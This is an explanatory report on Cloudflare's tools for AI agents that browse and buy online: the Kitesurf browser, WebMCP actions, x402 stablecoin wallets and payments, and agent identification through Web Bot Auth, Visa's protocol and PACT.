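An agent can probably use Kitesurf for the first part of an online purchase, such as searching a shop and filling a cart. Kitesurf is less suited to logging in, and it has no live view that lets a person take over if the agent gets stuck. Neither Cloudflare nor the press appears to have documented a completed purchase with it.

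What an agent can do also depends on how it connects to the browser. It can read a product page with a single web request, but to click through a checkout it needs a connection that stays open.

### One request for one page

Each of Browser Run's Quick Actions does one job in response to one web request. The agent's software sends the customer's access key and the page's address, and adds `browser=kitesurf` to select Kitesurf. If the agent asks for a screenshot, it gets back an image file. Copes lists other results it can request, including the finished HTML, a PDF, the page's links, and Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links).

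An agent can also request the accessibility tree, a list of the page's elements that browsers prepare for screen readers. For a page that sells a keyboard, the agent might send this:

```json
{ "url": "https://shop.example/keyboard" }
```

The main part of the reply would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "role": "RootWebArea",
  "name": "Wireless keyboard",
  "children": [
    { "role": "heading", "name": "Wireless keyboard, $89" },
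    { "role": "combobox", "name": "Layout" },
    { "role": "button", "name": "Add to cart" }
  ]
}
```

A model can use this to identify the page's layout menu and cart button without reading the HTML or interpreting a picture. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, an agent can also get several formats from one request. That would help if it needed text for the price and a screenshot for the color.

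Prices often load a moment after the rest of the page, so the request can make the browser wait until network activity has almost stopped or a particular element appears. Copes prefers to wait for an element when he knows the page, because it is faster and more precise.

Quick Actions suit price comparison. Since the launch, Cloudflare has raised the default limit for paying customers from 10 requests a second to 30, enough in theory for 1,800 product pages a minute. Quick Actions don't suit buying, because each request is a separate job and the cart has to be kept from one page to the next during a purchase.

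### Controlling the browser step by step

For a longer task, the agent's software opens a connection to Kitesurf and sends commands in the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), such as opening a page or clicking a button. Kitesurf returns a result for each command. Copes did this with a normal Playwright script in which only the browser's address was specific to Kitesurf.

A fixed script repeats steps that a developer chose in advance, so it can fail when a shop redesigns its page. An agent uses a model to choose each command based on the previous result. This makes it more flexible than a script, but slower and more expensive, because the model has to run at every step.

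An AI application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor can connect to Kitesurf through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The user adds Kitesurf's address and their access key to the application's settings. The application then starts Chrome DevTools MCP, a small program made by the Chrome DevTools team that gives the model tools for using a browser. When the model chooses a tool, the program sends the corresponding CDP commands to Kitesurf and passes the result back. Copes recommends giving the agent narrow instructions and a short session, and keeping the access key out of shared code.

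At least one of that program's options, the URL allowlist, doesn't work with Kitesurf. In Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist*, a developer tried to use it to restrict an agent to one test site. The program connected, but the first action on the page failed because the allowlist requires Chrome 149 or later and Kitesurf identifies itself as Chrome 145.

A shopper might want such a restriction to keep an agent on a few chosen shops. Browser Run has its own version, called guardrails, which blocks requests to any site not on the customer's list. The list would have to include the shop's payment company and any other site that supplies the shop's scripts or images. Cloudflare doesn't say in its announcement of guardrails whether they work in Kitesurf.

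### Calling "add to cart" by name

An agent that works from screenshots adds a product to the cart by finding the button, clicking it and looking at the page again to see what happened. With WebMCP, the draft standard for named actions, the shop can let the agent use the site's existing code for adding a product directly.

freshman.tech's *WebMCP* uses the example of a shopper who wants a wireless mechanical keyboard for less than $100, with a rating of at least 4.5. A shop could offer an action called `search_products`, with inputs for the type of product, the highest price and the lowest rating. It could offer another called `add_to_cart`, to which the agent might send this:

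```json
{ "product_id": "kb-204", "quantity": 1 }
```

The shop describes each action and the inputs it accepts, so the agent knows, for example, that a quantity has to be a number. Code on the page then carries out the action and returns a result, such as the new contents of the cart. If the shop moves a button or changes its label, the agent's call can stay the same. Galilee and colleagues add that these actions run inside the page, so they use the visitor's existing session.

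Cloudflare's *WebMCP* gives the example of an agent booking a hotel on a demonstration site for a hotel chain. The agent calls `search_location` with "Paris", and the results page then offers a new action, `filter_search_results`, which the agent calls with "breakfast". After choosing a hotel, it calls `start_booking` with no inputs, then `complete_booking` with the guest's first name, last name and email address. The site holds the `complete_booking` call until someone presses a button to confirm the reservation.

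Kitesurf has supported WebMCP since September. Browser Run's Chromium supports it only in experimental sessions, which Cloudflare tells customers not to use in production. Kitesurf also supports a simpler method for site owners, in which they add a name and description to an existing form and the browser turns the form into an action.

Some of the missing parts matter for shopping. Kitesurf doesn't give CDP clients the actions offered inside embedded frames or pop-up windows, so an agent couldn't use any actions a payment company offered in its own frame. It also lacks the draft's permissions policy for actions and can't filter actions by the site they come from.

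The hotel's confirmation button is a bigger problem because Kitesurf has no live view, so nobody can press the button while an agent is working through Chrome DevTools MCP. Cloudflare suggests doing such actions by hand in Kitesurf's public playground, which helps a developer test the site but doesn't let the agent finish its booking.

According to Chrome for Developers (2026), WebMCP is meant mainly for browsers on a user's own computer, with a person present, although it may work in a headless browser. An agent also has to visit a site to find out whether it offers any actions, so WebMCP doesn't help the agent decide which shops to try.

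An agent can use a shop without WebMCP, and most of WebMCP's benefit depends on how many shops adopt it. Chrome released an early preview of WebMCP in February 2026 and began a wider trial in June. Search Engine Journal reports that WebMCP still needed a large platform whose sites offered actions and an agent that people could use with them. Shopify and OpenAI supplied these in August. Shops that use Shopify's Liquid templates already have WebMCP tools, according to nekuda's company newsletter, *Cloudflare Agents Week Recap*. An agent in Kitesurf might therefore be able to call named actions at real shops, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

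### Cloudflare's switch for site owners

Cloudflare also offers WebMCP to the sites that use its network. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* announced a developer preview that a site owner can turn on in Cloudflare's dashboard without changing the site's code. Cloudflare then adds one line to each page as it sends the page to the visitor. The line loads a small script, called a bridge, which registers actions if the visitor's browser supports WebMCP and otherwise does nothing.

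Many shops would get less from the preview than the title suggests, because one of its two packs of actions only reads information about where a page's images came from, such as the software that made them. That pack reports who signed the information but doesn't verify the signature.

The other pack copies actions from the site's own MCP server, a service that lets AI models use the site's functions. If a shop's server offers `search_products`, the bridge makes it available on the page. A shop without an MCP server gets no actions for searching or buying, so its owner still has to build them or get them from another company.

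If the server exists, the bridge connects it to the page so the owner doesn't have to write that connection. It also sends each call with the visitor's existing session, which should let the shop find the right cart. Rowe suggests that owners test the result by opening their site in Browser Run.

### From search to receipt

Suppose an agent has to buy the keyboard from a shop that offers no named actions. Cloudflare's Kitesurf documentation doesn't cover shopping, so the last column of this table is inferred from the features and limits it does describe.

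| Step | What the agent has to do | Can Kitesurf do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fill in the search box and read the results | Probably, unless the shop runs a bot challenge |
| Product page | Choose a layout and read the price | Probably, but product videos and 3D views won't work |
| Cart | Add the keyboard and check the total | Probably, in one short session |
| Login | Sign in to the buyer's account | Perhaps briefly, but not for a long session |
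| Address | Fill in a form and choose a delivery option | Probably |
| Payment | Enter card details and pass any check by the bank | Unclear |
| Confirmation | Find the order number and the amount charged | Probably, if the order went through |

"Probably" means that the step uses ordinary page features, though any particular shop may still fail.

A bot challenge can stop the agent at any step. Some challenges check whether the technical details a browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection match those of a real browser. Cloudflare says Kitesurf cannot yet handle these challenges. Copes stresses that Kitesurf is not a tool for getting around bot protection. According to InfoQ, agent developers on Reddit have asked whether a browser from a company that blocks bots will be able to pass bot detection. That depends partly on how Cloudflare's own defenses treat Kitesurf.

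#### Keeping the cart

Shops commonly recognize a visitor's cart by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. Martinho and colleagues write that Kitesurf keeps a separate set of cookies for each page, but they don't explain whether "page" means a browser tab or a single document. If it means a tab, the cart should survive as the agent moves through the shop, but it might appear empty if the shop opens its checkout in a new tab. A developer can check whether the cart survives by adding a product and following the shop's link to the checkout.

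#### Logging in

At the launch, Martinho and colleagues gave a ten-minute logged-in session as an example of what Kitesurf couldn't support. Cloudflare now describes the limit as a "long-running, authenticated session", without specifying a length. Neither description rules out a quick login and purchase.

Even a quick login can stall, especially in a fresh session, where the shop has no cookie from an earlier visit to help it recognize the browser. The shop may then send a code to the buyer's phone, and the agent has to wait for someone to provide it. If the shop allows guest checkout, the agent can skip the login.

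#### Paying and checking the order

The address usually goes into an ordinary form, but card details often go into a payment company's frame within the page. Cloudflare doesn't report testing Kitesurf on any of these frames. A bank may also ask the cardholder to approve the payment in an app.

Retrying in Chromium when a result is incomplete, as Copes recommends, is risky once the agent has placed the order. If only the confirmation page failed to load, a retry could buy a second keyboard, so the agent should first check for a confirmation email or an entry in the shop's order history.

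Cloudflare appears not to have removed any of these limits since the launch. They were still in its documentation in mid-November, and Cloudflare wrote that month that the team was still working on web standards, rendering accuracy and performance.

### Switching to Chromium, or to a person

A developer can switch to Chromium by removing `browser=kitesurf` from the address. This starts a new browser, and Cloudflare describes no way to move an open session into it, so the agent would probably have to fill the cart again unless the shop had saved it in the buyer's account.

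It makes more sense to choose the browser before the purchase begins. An agent could compare products in Kitesurf and then buy the chosen one in Chromium. At the speeds in Cloudflare's benchmark, extracting the HTML of 50 product pages would take about 11 seconds of processor time in Kitesurf and 44 in Chromium. The purchase needs only one session, so running it in Chromium adds little processor time.

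Chromium also gives the buyer a chance to help. In Browser Run, a person can open a live view of the agent's session and click or type in it. At first, the developer's program had to send the person a link and keep checking whether they had finished. Cloudflare later added commands for the handover, which work like this:

1. The agent's program requests a link to the live view and sends it to the person.
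2. The program pauses and gives the person an instruction, such as to log in. It also sets a time limit, which is ten minutes in Cloudflare's example.
3. The person opens the link and does the step in the same browser session.
4. Browser Run tells the program whether the handover succeeded, or why it failed, and the program continues.

The person can type a password or card number straight into the shop's page, so the agent doesn't need it in advance. But Browser Run can record sessions, and Cloudflare says these recordings include keyboard events. Before anyone types a password or card number in a recorded session, the customer should check whether the recording will store it. Recordings can also be useful, because a replay may show whether the shop accepted an order before something went wrong.

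The developer can send a link that lets someone supervise without clicking or typing. Kitesurf sessions have no live view, so none of this works there. Even with Chromium, a purchase can still fail because the shop may refuse automated visitors.

### What Cloudflare has demonstrated

Cloudflare's shopping demonstrations used Chromium and came before Kitesurf. In one recording from April, an automated browser visited the Sentry Shop and added a bomber jacket to the cart. Another demonstration, involving a lava lamp on Amazon, stopped at the sign-in, where a person had to take over. Cloudflare doesn't report whether anyone completed either order.

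The hotel example goes further and ends with a confirmed reservation. But the hotel chain's site is a demonstration, and none of the steps Cloudflare describes involves a payment. Cloudflare's instructions for using an agent also rely on Chromium's live view for the confirmation.

Press coverage doesn't establish whether the browser can buy from an ordinary online shop. The Next Web's *Cloudflare built a browser for AI agents* emphasizes structured content, low cost and isolation. Zorz describes a tool for loading pages, running their scripts and taking screenshots, and TechRepublic advises businesses to assess the limits of the beta. The strongest suggestion of shopping was Fortune's August headline about an "ID tool and wallet for AI shopping", but it referred to Cloudflare's wallets, not its browser.

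Even after Cloudflare releases those wallets, an agent won't be able to use them to pay at an ordinary shop. They will only work with sellers that accept stablecoins through x402, a protocol for attaching a payment to a web request. The keyboard shop's checkout requires a card number.

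## How do Cloudflare's agent wallets work?

Cloudflare plans two kinds of wallet. The owner of a Cloudflare account will keep stablecoins in an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for agents, with limits on what each agent can spend. The agents will pay sellers through x402.

The wallets are still unreleased, so Cloudflare's announcements are the only guide to how they will behave, but x402 already works.

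### The owner's wallet and the agent's wallet

The owner will be able to add money to the Account Wallet, assign some of it to agents and withdraw the rest. Papper says Cloudflare will start with simple ways to convert ordinary money into stablecoins and back, in the places it supports. Eligible users could also deposit stablecoins they already own.

An agent will use its Virtual Wallet through an API key, a secret code that one program uses to identify itself to another. The owner can set three limits:

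- an allowance, which caps the agent's total spending, for example in a week
- an allow list of the sellers it may pay
- a maximum size for any one transaction

The allowance limits how much the owner can lose if the agent chooses badly, and the transaction limit stops the agent from spending the whole allowance on one expensive request. The allow list fits less well with Papper's main argument for the wallets, that agents could try dozens or hundreds of services and pick the best. An agent that may pay only approved sellers can't discover new ones. An owner who wants the agent to explore would have to do without the list, if Cloudflare permits that, and rely on a small allowance.

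When a user or agent reaches a limit, they can ask someone with authority over the Account Wallet for a manual override. That person checks whether the spending was intentional and can then raise the limit or add money once. Unusually fast spending may also lead to a review. An agent that reaches a limit overnight might have to wait until morning for an override, and Papper doesn't explain how an agent would make the request or what it would do in the meantime.

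### An x402 payment, step by step

Web servers answer each request with a three-digit code, such as 404 for "Not Found". Code 402 means "Payment Required", and websites hardly used it until Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, built x402 around it.

Suppose a research agent wants a company's latest sales figures from a data service that charges one cent per request. The payment would go like this:

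1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the figures.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the payment terms.
3. The agent's software signs a payment. The signature is a piece of cryptographic data that proves the wallet authorized a transfer of that amount to that seller. With a Cloudflare wallet, the owner's limits would presumably apply here.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
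5. A facilitator, a service that handles the payment technology for the seller, verifies the payment. It checks, for example, that the signature is valid and the wallet holds enough money.
6. The server delivers the figures, and the facilitator settles the payment by submitting the transfer to a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. The stablecoins move to the seller's wallet.

In simplified form, the terms in the second step might look like this:

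```json
{
  "price": "0.01",
  "asset": "USDC",
  "network": "Base",
  "payTo": "the seller's wallet address"
}
```

USDC is a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and Base is Coinbase's blockchain. The agent needs no account with the data service and doesn't go through a checkout page. Cloudflare aims to settle payments in less than a second.

The order of delivery and settlement affects who bears the loss when something fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has a similar tool for sellers, verifies payment before fetching the content, according to AWS's *Payment networks and settlement*. It settles the payment only after the seller's server has responded successfully, so the agent doesn't pay if that server crashes. It then includes a confirmation in its reply to the agent. Lohe and colleagues say that Cloudflare's tool will verify payments before letting requests through, but they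 don't say when it will settle them. If it settled before delivery, an agent could pay for a page that never arrived and would have to ask the seller for a refund.

For services that can't give an exact price in advance, Cloudflare describes a version of x402 called "upto", in which the agent authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for the resources used. An image generator might charge up to $2, depending on how much computing power it needed.

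### A $10 allowance in practice

Suppose the owner gives the research agent a $10 allowance and a transaction limit of $0.05. The allow list contains two data services, one that charges $0.01 per call and another that charges $0.10. If there are no fees, the limits would work like this:

| What the agent tries | Allowance left before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A $0.01 call | $10.00 | Goes through |
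| A $0.10 call | $9.99 | Fails because it exceeds the transaction limit |
| A $0.01 call to an unlisted seller | $9.99 | Fails because the seller isn't on the list |
| Its 1,000th successful $0.01 call | $0.01 | Goes through and uses up the allowance |
| Another $0.01 call | $0.00 | Fails because no allowance is left |

The agent can't make even one $0.10 call, although its allowance would cover 100 of them. Splitting the payment in two wouldn't help, because the seller requires the full price with each request.

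After 600 cheap calls, the agent would have $4 left. If the owner then raised the transaction limit to $0.10, the agent could spend the $4 on 40 calls to the expensive service or another 400 to the cheap one.

An "upto" payment makes the transaction limit harder to apply. A service might require authorization for $0.10 even though a typical call costs $0.03. Cloudflare hasn't said which amount the wallet would compare with the $0.05 limit. The higher one would be safer, since the wallet has to sign before anyone knows the final charge. Cloudflare also hasn't published how the allowance works when an agent makes several payments at once, as InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out.

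### How a site charges an agent

A site owner who uses Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway writes a rule that sets which requests to charge for and how much. Lohe and colleagues give an example rule that charges $0.01 for every request to an address beginning with `/api/premium/`. Another charges $0.001 for an upload plus $0.01 per megabyte, so a 20-megabyte file would cost $0.201.

Lohe and colleagues also suggest charging $0.99 for each customer-support problem that an agent's request resolves, with no charge if the work fails. This would be harder to automate than a fee per request, because someone has to decide whether the problem is solved. They don't explain who would decide.

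A site that already has paying customers can use the gateway to charge only callers without accounts. When a caller hasn't logged in, the site's server normally returns code 401, "Unauthorized". The gateway can replace that reply with a 402 that includes a price, so an agent without an account can buy a single request. Customers with accounts can use the site as before.

Cloudflare enforces the rules in its own data centers, in more than 330 cities, before a request reaches the site's server. The gateway sends the price, checks the payment and passes on the request only if the payment is valid. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, also says the site's server receives only requests that agents have paid for. A small site therefore doesn't have to handle thousands of payments itself, but this works only for sites that use Cloudflare's network.

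The buyer's stablecoins go directly to the seller's wallet. The seller can spend them or exchange them for ordinary money in a bank account. Sellers can require agents to identify themselves as well as pay.

Developers can accept x402 payments without the gateway. Cloudflare's *Charge for HTTP content* offers a ready-made program for Workers that sits in front of a server, asks for payment and forwards the request once payment is verified. A developer must install and maintain this program, whereas the gateway lets a site owner manage prices for many applications in one place.

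Cloudflare opened another payment program, Pay Per Use, on the same day as the gateway's beta. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). Publishers earn money from the uses that buyers report (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026), so they depend on honest reporting, while a seller on the gateway gets a valid payment before handing anything over.

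### What works in December 2026

According to Grigera Naón, the gateway's closed beta takes payments in USDC, settles them on Base, and is open only to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. Cloudflare's own wallets aren't available, so buyers presumably pay from other companies' wallets.

| Part | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wallet name | Available to reserve |
| Account Wallet | No public release |
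| Virtual Wallets | No public release |
| Monetization Gateway | Closed beta in the United States |
| Cloudflare's x402 tools for developers | Available |

The developer tools include both the program for charging agents and software that lets agents make x402 payments. Developers can test both with free imitation USDC. They can already build an agent that pays for data, but they have to supply the wallet and any spending limits.

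Grigera Naón's September article describes agents as already able to spend from a wallet linked to cloudflare.pay, but Cloudflare hasn't announced this. On 22 November, the newest post in Cloudflare's list of blog posts about payments was about the gateway beta.

Customers can already pay their Cloudflare bills in USDC. Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* explains that they choose "Crypto" at checkout and connect a wallet through the payments company Stripe. This payment option doesn't give an agent a balance to spend elsewhere.

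#### Who holds the money, and what it costs

The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Stablecoin Wallets for AI Agents, Opens cloudflare.pay Handles* notes that Papper didn't say in August whether Cloudflare or another company would hold the funds, or what Cloudflare would charge. Papper also didn't name the blockchains, the stablecoins or the partners that would convert money. Cloudflare doesn't appear to have disclosed these details since.

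Whoever controls a wallet's cryptographic key can move the money in it. Virtual Wallets work through API keys, which suggests that Cloudflare or a partner will hold the cryptographic key and sign payments for the agent. That company could then easily enforce the limits, because the agent couldn't sign payments itself. But the owner would depend on the company to keep the money safe and return it on request.

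Even a tiny fee could matter at these prices. If Cloudflare charged the buyer $0.002 per payment, the $10 allowance in the example would cover 833 one-cent calls instead of 1,000. A blockchain may also charge for the transfer. Lohe and colleagues describe that cost as a fraction of a cent, which is negligible on a ten-cent purchase but could exceed the price of a $0.001 purchase.

### What happened to NET Dollar?

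Cloudflare (2025) announced plans on 25 September 2025 for its own dollar stablecoin, NET Dollar, for payments by AI agents. More than fourteen months later, the coin appears not to have launched, and Cloudflare doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it has dropped the plan.

Cloudflare couldn't issue NET Dollar alone. The GENIUS Act, an American law passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have a federal or state license. Early in 2026, the newsletter Stablecoin Brief reported that Cloudflare had no license and wasn't applying for one. Coinbase and another crypto company, Zerohash, were candidates to issue the coin, but Cloudflare hadn't chosen between them.

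Cloudflare's payment tools never depended on NET Dollar. An early x402 demonstration used USDC, as the gateway's beta does now. In July, Lohe and colleagues named USDC and Open USD as examples of suitable stablecoins, without mentioning NET Dollar. Open USD was then a day old, and Visa, Stripe and about 140 other organizations were backing it as a challenger to Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, according to *Visa, Stripe and 140 others back new Open USD stablecoin* (Riley, 2026). With so many companies behind a shared coin, Cloudflare may have had less reason to promote its own.

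### Why data comes before shoes

Cloudflare expects agents to buy data, articles and API calls. These are cheap, and the seller can deliver them in its reply to the agent's request. A pair of shoes, by contrast, costs far more, takes days to arrive and may be the wrong size.

The usual card fees make very small purchases impractical. stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments* notes that Stripe's standard US fee is 2.9 percent plus $0.30. A seller would pay $2.62 on an $80 pair of shoes, but about 30 times the purchase price on a one-cent request.

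Lohe and colleagues expect most of an agent's spending to happen before checkout. An agent looking for shoes might pay a few cents for a web search and a cent for data on which brands run small. It could then buy the shoes with an ordinary card payment.

A card also lets the buyer ask the bank to reverse the payment if the shoes never arrive, which matters more for a loss of $80 than for a loss of a cent. Lohe and colleagues count "zero chargebacks" among the advantages of stablecoins, but this mainly benefits sellers. Liang and Neiman (2026) warn in *Stablecoins After GENIUS* that the features that make stablecoins attractive for payments can also reduce protections for users.

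Cloudflare had considered both problems a year earlier, in September 2025. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposed delaying settlement to leave time for disputes, and combining many small charges into one payment. It also gave the example of an assistant buying accessories for a Halloween costume from several shops, and suggested that later versions of x402 could accept cards and bank accounts. Papper's wallet announcement doesn't include any of this.

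#### Are stablecoins necessary?

Lohe and colleagues say other payment systems can't move such small sums so quickly and cheaply. But a seller can take $10 by card in advance and deduct a cent for each call. At Stripe's standard price, the card fee for those 1,000 calls would be $0.59, or about 6 percent.

This works well for a company that uses the same data service every day, but an agent trying twenty services would need twenty accounts and $200 in deposits, most of which it might never use. With x402, the agent could try each service for a cent and pay nothing more to those it rejected. The case for the wallets is therefore strongest when an agent is comparing unfamiliar sellers, the use Papper emphasizes.

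### Other companies' wallets

Cloudflare is entering a field with several established competitors, some of which also supply parts of its system.

Coinbase offers its own agent wallets. It also created x402 and runs the Base network, and Cloudflare's x402 examples all use Coinbase's facilitator. Agents can use x402 without a Cloudflare wallet, so Coinbase could benefit from the gateway's growth even if few people choose Cloudflare Wallets.

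Stripe has announced tools that let agents hold funds or make payments. It also has a protocol called MPP that competes with x402. Both are built on code 402 but settle payments differently, according to Zuplo, which sells API management software. Cloudflare supports both protocols for developers. Software made for MPP can buy from existing x402 sellers without changes, so those sellers can reach Stripe's users too.

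AWS is ahead of Cloudflare both in letting agents pay and in letting sellers charge them. In May 2026, it launched stablecoin payments for agents with Coinbase and Stripe, according to Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments*. In June, it made its tool for charging agents generally available, two weeks before Cloudflare opened a waiting list for the gateway, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026). AWS says it never handles the money buyers send to sellers.

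MoonPay has done more to reach ordinary consumers. In August, it connected its payment and wallet tool to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In March, it had released the Open Wallet Standard with PayPal and the Ethereum Foundation, making the code available to other developers.

Cloudflare's main advantage is the size of its network, which by the company's count serves about one in five websites. InfoQ argues that Cloudflare can bring together sellers who charge agents and agents that can pay. But sites on the network become sellers only if they choose to charge. Because x402 is an open protocol, sellers who use it could in principle accept payments from agents with rival wallets.

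The competitors also share control of the protocol. Cloudflare and Coinbase announced the x402 Foundation in September 2025. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, formally launched it in July 2026 with 40 members, including Stripe, AWS, Google, Visa and Mastercard.

### How much do agents buy through x402?

By early August 2026, x402 had settled 160.6 million transactions worth $41.2 million, an average of about 26 cents each, according to figures The Defiant published from the tracker Agent Economy. The totals cover seven blockchains and 18 facilitators, and include no transactions from Cloudflare's wallets.

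It's hard to tell how much of this was real commerce. Agent Economy counts transfers from blockchain addresses it has identified as belonging to facilitators. It says its totals include tests, infrastructure traffic and repeated calls to the same service. Trackers that follow fewer facilitators report lower figures. These counts also can't show whether one person owned both the paying and receiving wallets, or whether an AI agent chose the purchase.

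The average payment may not be typical either. If 99 percent of the transactions had been for one cent, the other 1 percent would have averaged almost $25 and accounted for most of the money. A breakdown by size would show whether agents were buying small amounts of data, but The Defiant doesn't give one.

The dollar total is modest for a protocol with such large backers, even if every payment was genuine. In July, stock3 described agents' adoption of stablecoin payments as limited. Four Pillars compares an agent to a customer in a shop with no checkout counter, and notes that nobody knows whether the customer would have paid, because nobody asked. The gateway will let many more sites charge agents, but its beta is still too small to show how often agents or their owners will agree to pay.

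## How can a site tell whose agent is visiting?

A seller can accept an x402 payment without knowing who is buying. That is convenient for a one-cent request, but many sellers want to know whether a visitor is a new customer, a returning one or a fraudster. They can't tell from an ordinary web request, so Cloudflare and other companies are developing ways for agents to identify themselves, or at least to show that someone vouches for them.

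Papper points out that a seller can easily offer a person or a company a one-week free trial, but one person can now run dozens of agents. Suppose a data service gives each new customer $5 of credit. Someone who sends 30 agents, each posing as a new customer, could collect $150 in credit, and the service would record 30 customers instead of one.

Fraud checks become harder too, because a real customer's agent can look much like a malicious bot. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that transactions started by malicious bots rose 25 percent in six months, and 40 percent in the United States. These percentages don't show how common such transactions are.

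Sites have long recognized bots by their user-agent strings and network addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why neither is reliable. Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string, as Kitesurf does with Chrome's, and a network address may belong to a cloud company that rents it out.

### How Web Bot Auth works

With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests so that a site can check where they came from. The agent's operator, meaning the person or company that runs it, first creates a pair of matching keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. The process then goes like this:

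1. The operator publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. It adds the signature, the time when the signature expires, and the web address where the site can find the public key.
3. The site downloads the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
4. If the signature is valid, the site decides whether to let the agent in, limit its requests or block it.

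A signed request for a page of keyboards might look like this, with the long codes left out:

```
GET /keyboards HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
  keyid="..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

This signature covers the shop's domain and the operator's address, and expires after five minutes. It doesn't cover the page the agent asked for, so anyone who copied the signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and suggest that agents also sign the page's path and the type of request.

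The site must also check that the key came from the address named in the request. Otherwise, an agent could sign with its own key, give a well-known company's address and pass as that company.

Operators can replace their keys without losing their reputation, because sites recognize them by their web address. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from their website, but other sites may accept it until their saved copies expire. In one of the draft's examples, a copy lasts a day.

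A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they wrote the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. On 1 September 2026, their proposal became a working-group document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is still a draft, but sites can already use the method. According to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, the company uses it to verify bots and agents for the sites on its network.

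### What a cloudflare.pay name adds

A public key is a long string of characters that means nothing to a person. Papper compares a cloudflare.pay name to a domain name, which saves people from remembering a server's numerical address. A shop employee who saw `research.example.cloudflare.pay` in a log could tell that the request came from the research agent of the account `example`.

Each request signed with Web Bot Auth already includes the operator's web address, which is human-readable. A company with its own domain could publish its agent's key at `research.example.com`. The Cloudflare name should be more useful to people without a domain. Unlike an ordinary domain, it also links the agent to a Cloudflare account and its future wallet.

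In the free-trial example, the seller could offer the $5 credit only to agents with cloudflare.pay names, and only once per account. If the 30 agents all used names under `example`, they would get $5 in total. Their owner could still try to open more accounts. Cloudflare allows one name per account, but its rules for names don't specify how many accounts a person may have.

Even a name that the seller has verified would leave most of a seller's questions open:

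| What the seller wants to know | What the name would show |
|---|---|
| Has this customer been here before? | Whether the same account has, if its agents gave their names |
| Which company owns the account? | Only what the name suggests |
| Is the agent honest? | Nothing |
| Did the owner approve this purchase? | Nothing |
| Can the owner pay? | Nothing |

An agent misled by an attacker would still have its usual name and could still produce valid signatures. The seller learns whether the agent can pay only when checking the payment.

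Papper doesn't explain how a site would check that an agent is entitled to the name it gives. For now, a seller who looks up a reserved name's public page learns nothing about the owner.

### Visa's protocol for card payments

A shop that takes cards may get more from Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare (2025) announced its part in the protocol in October 2025. Mastercard has a similar system called Agent Pay.

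Developers register their agents with Visa, which keeps the agents' public keys in its own directory. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, the agent's signature includes a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, a code the agent uses only once.

A shop on Cloudflare's network can leave the checking to Cloudflare, which gets the key from Visa's directory and confirms that the signature hasn't expired. It then checks the label, the nonce, and finally the signature. If a criminal copies and resends a signed payment request, Cloudflare can reject the copy because it has already seen the nonce.

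The agent can also send the shop information about the shopper. VentureBeat reports that this includes whether the shopper already has an account there and, optionally, payment details. This would help reduce the confusion that agents otherwise cause in customer records.

Visa says the signature lets a merchant verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act", which Web Bot Auth doesn't cover. But the signing key belongs to the registered agent, not the cardholder. The merchant therefore seems to rely on Visa to register trustworthy developers, and on those developers to report their users' wishes correctly. If a shopper asked for a black keyboard and the agent ordered a white one, the signature would still be valid.

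The two systems also use different labels. The Web Bot Auth draft requires the label `web-bot-auth` and lets sites ignore signatures with any other label, while Visa's protocol has separate labels for browsing and paying. An agent may be able to satisfy both systems by sending two signatures, since the draft allows more than one per request.

### Vouching for a visitor without a name

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let a site limit a visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is. Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, the companies want PACT to replace forced logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots.

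Mozilla (2026) starts from the idea that a site can often prevent abuse without identifying its visitors, as long as it can stop one visitor from making thousands of requests while posing as thousands of people. The site therefore has to tie its request limits to something an attacker can't cheaply obtain in large numbers, such as a phone number or a paid subscription.

Suppose someone pays for a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address from the sites they visit. PACT would work roughly like this:

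1. The VPN company gives the customer's browser a few tokens, called endorsements.
2. When the customer visits a shop, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential, which contains a hidden counter.
3. The browser presents the credential as the customer uses the shop. The shop can raise the counter after good behavior and lower it after bad.

Cryptography hides which company issued the endorsement, so the shop learns only that it came from one of the companies it trusts. The shop can check whether the visitor is still within the limit, but it can't see the counter's exact value or link one visit to the next.

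An agent could use its owner's credentials, but the owner's access would then suffer if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, the agent's operator could issue endorsements itself, and each site could decide whether to trust them.

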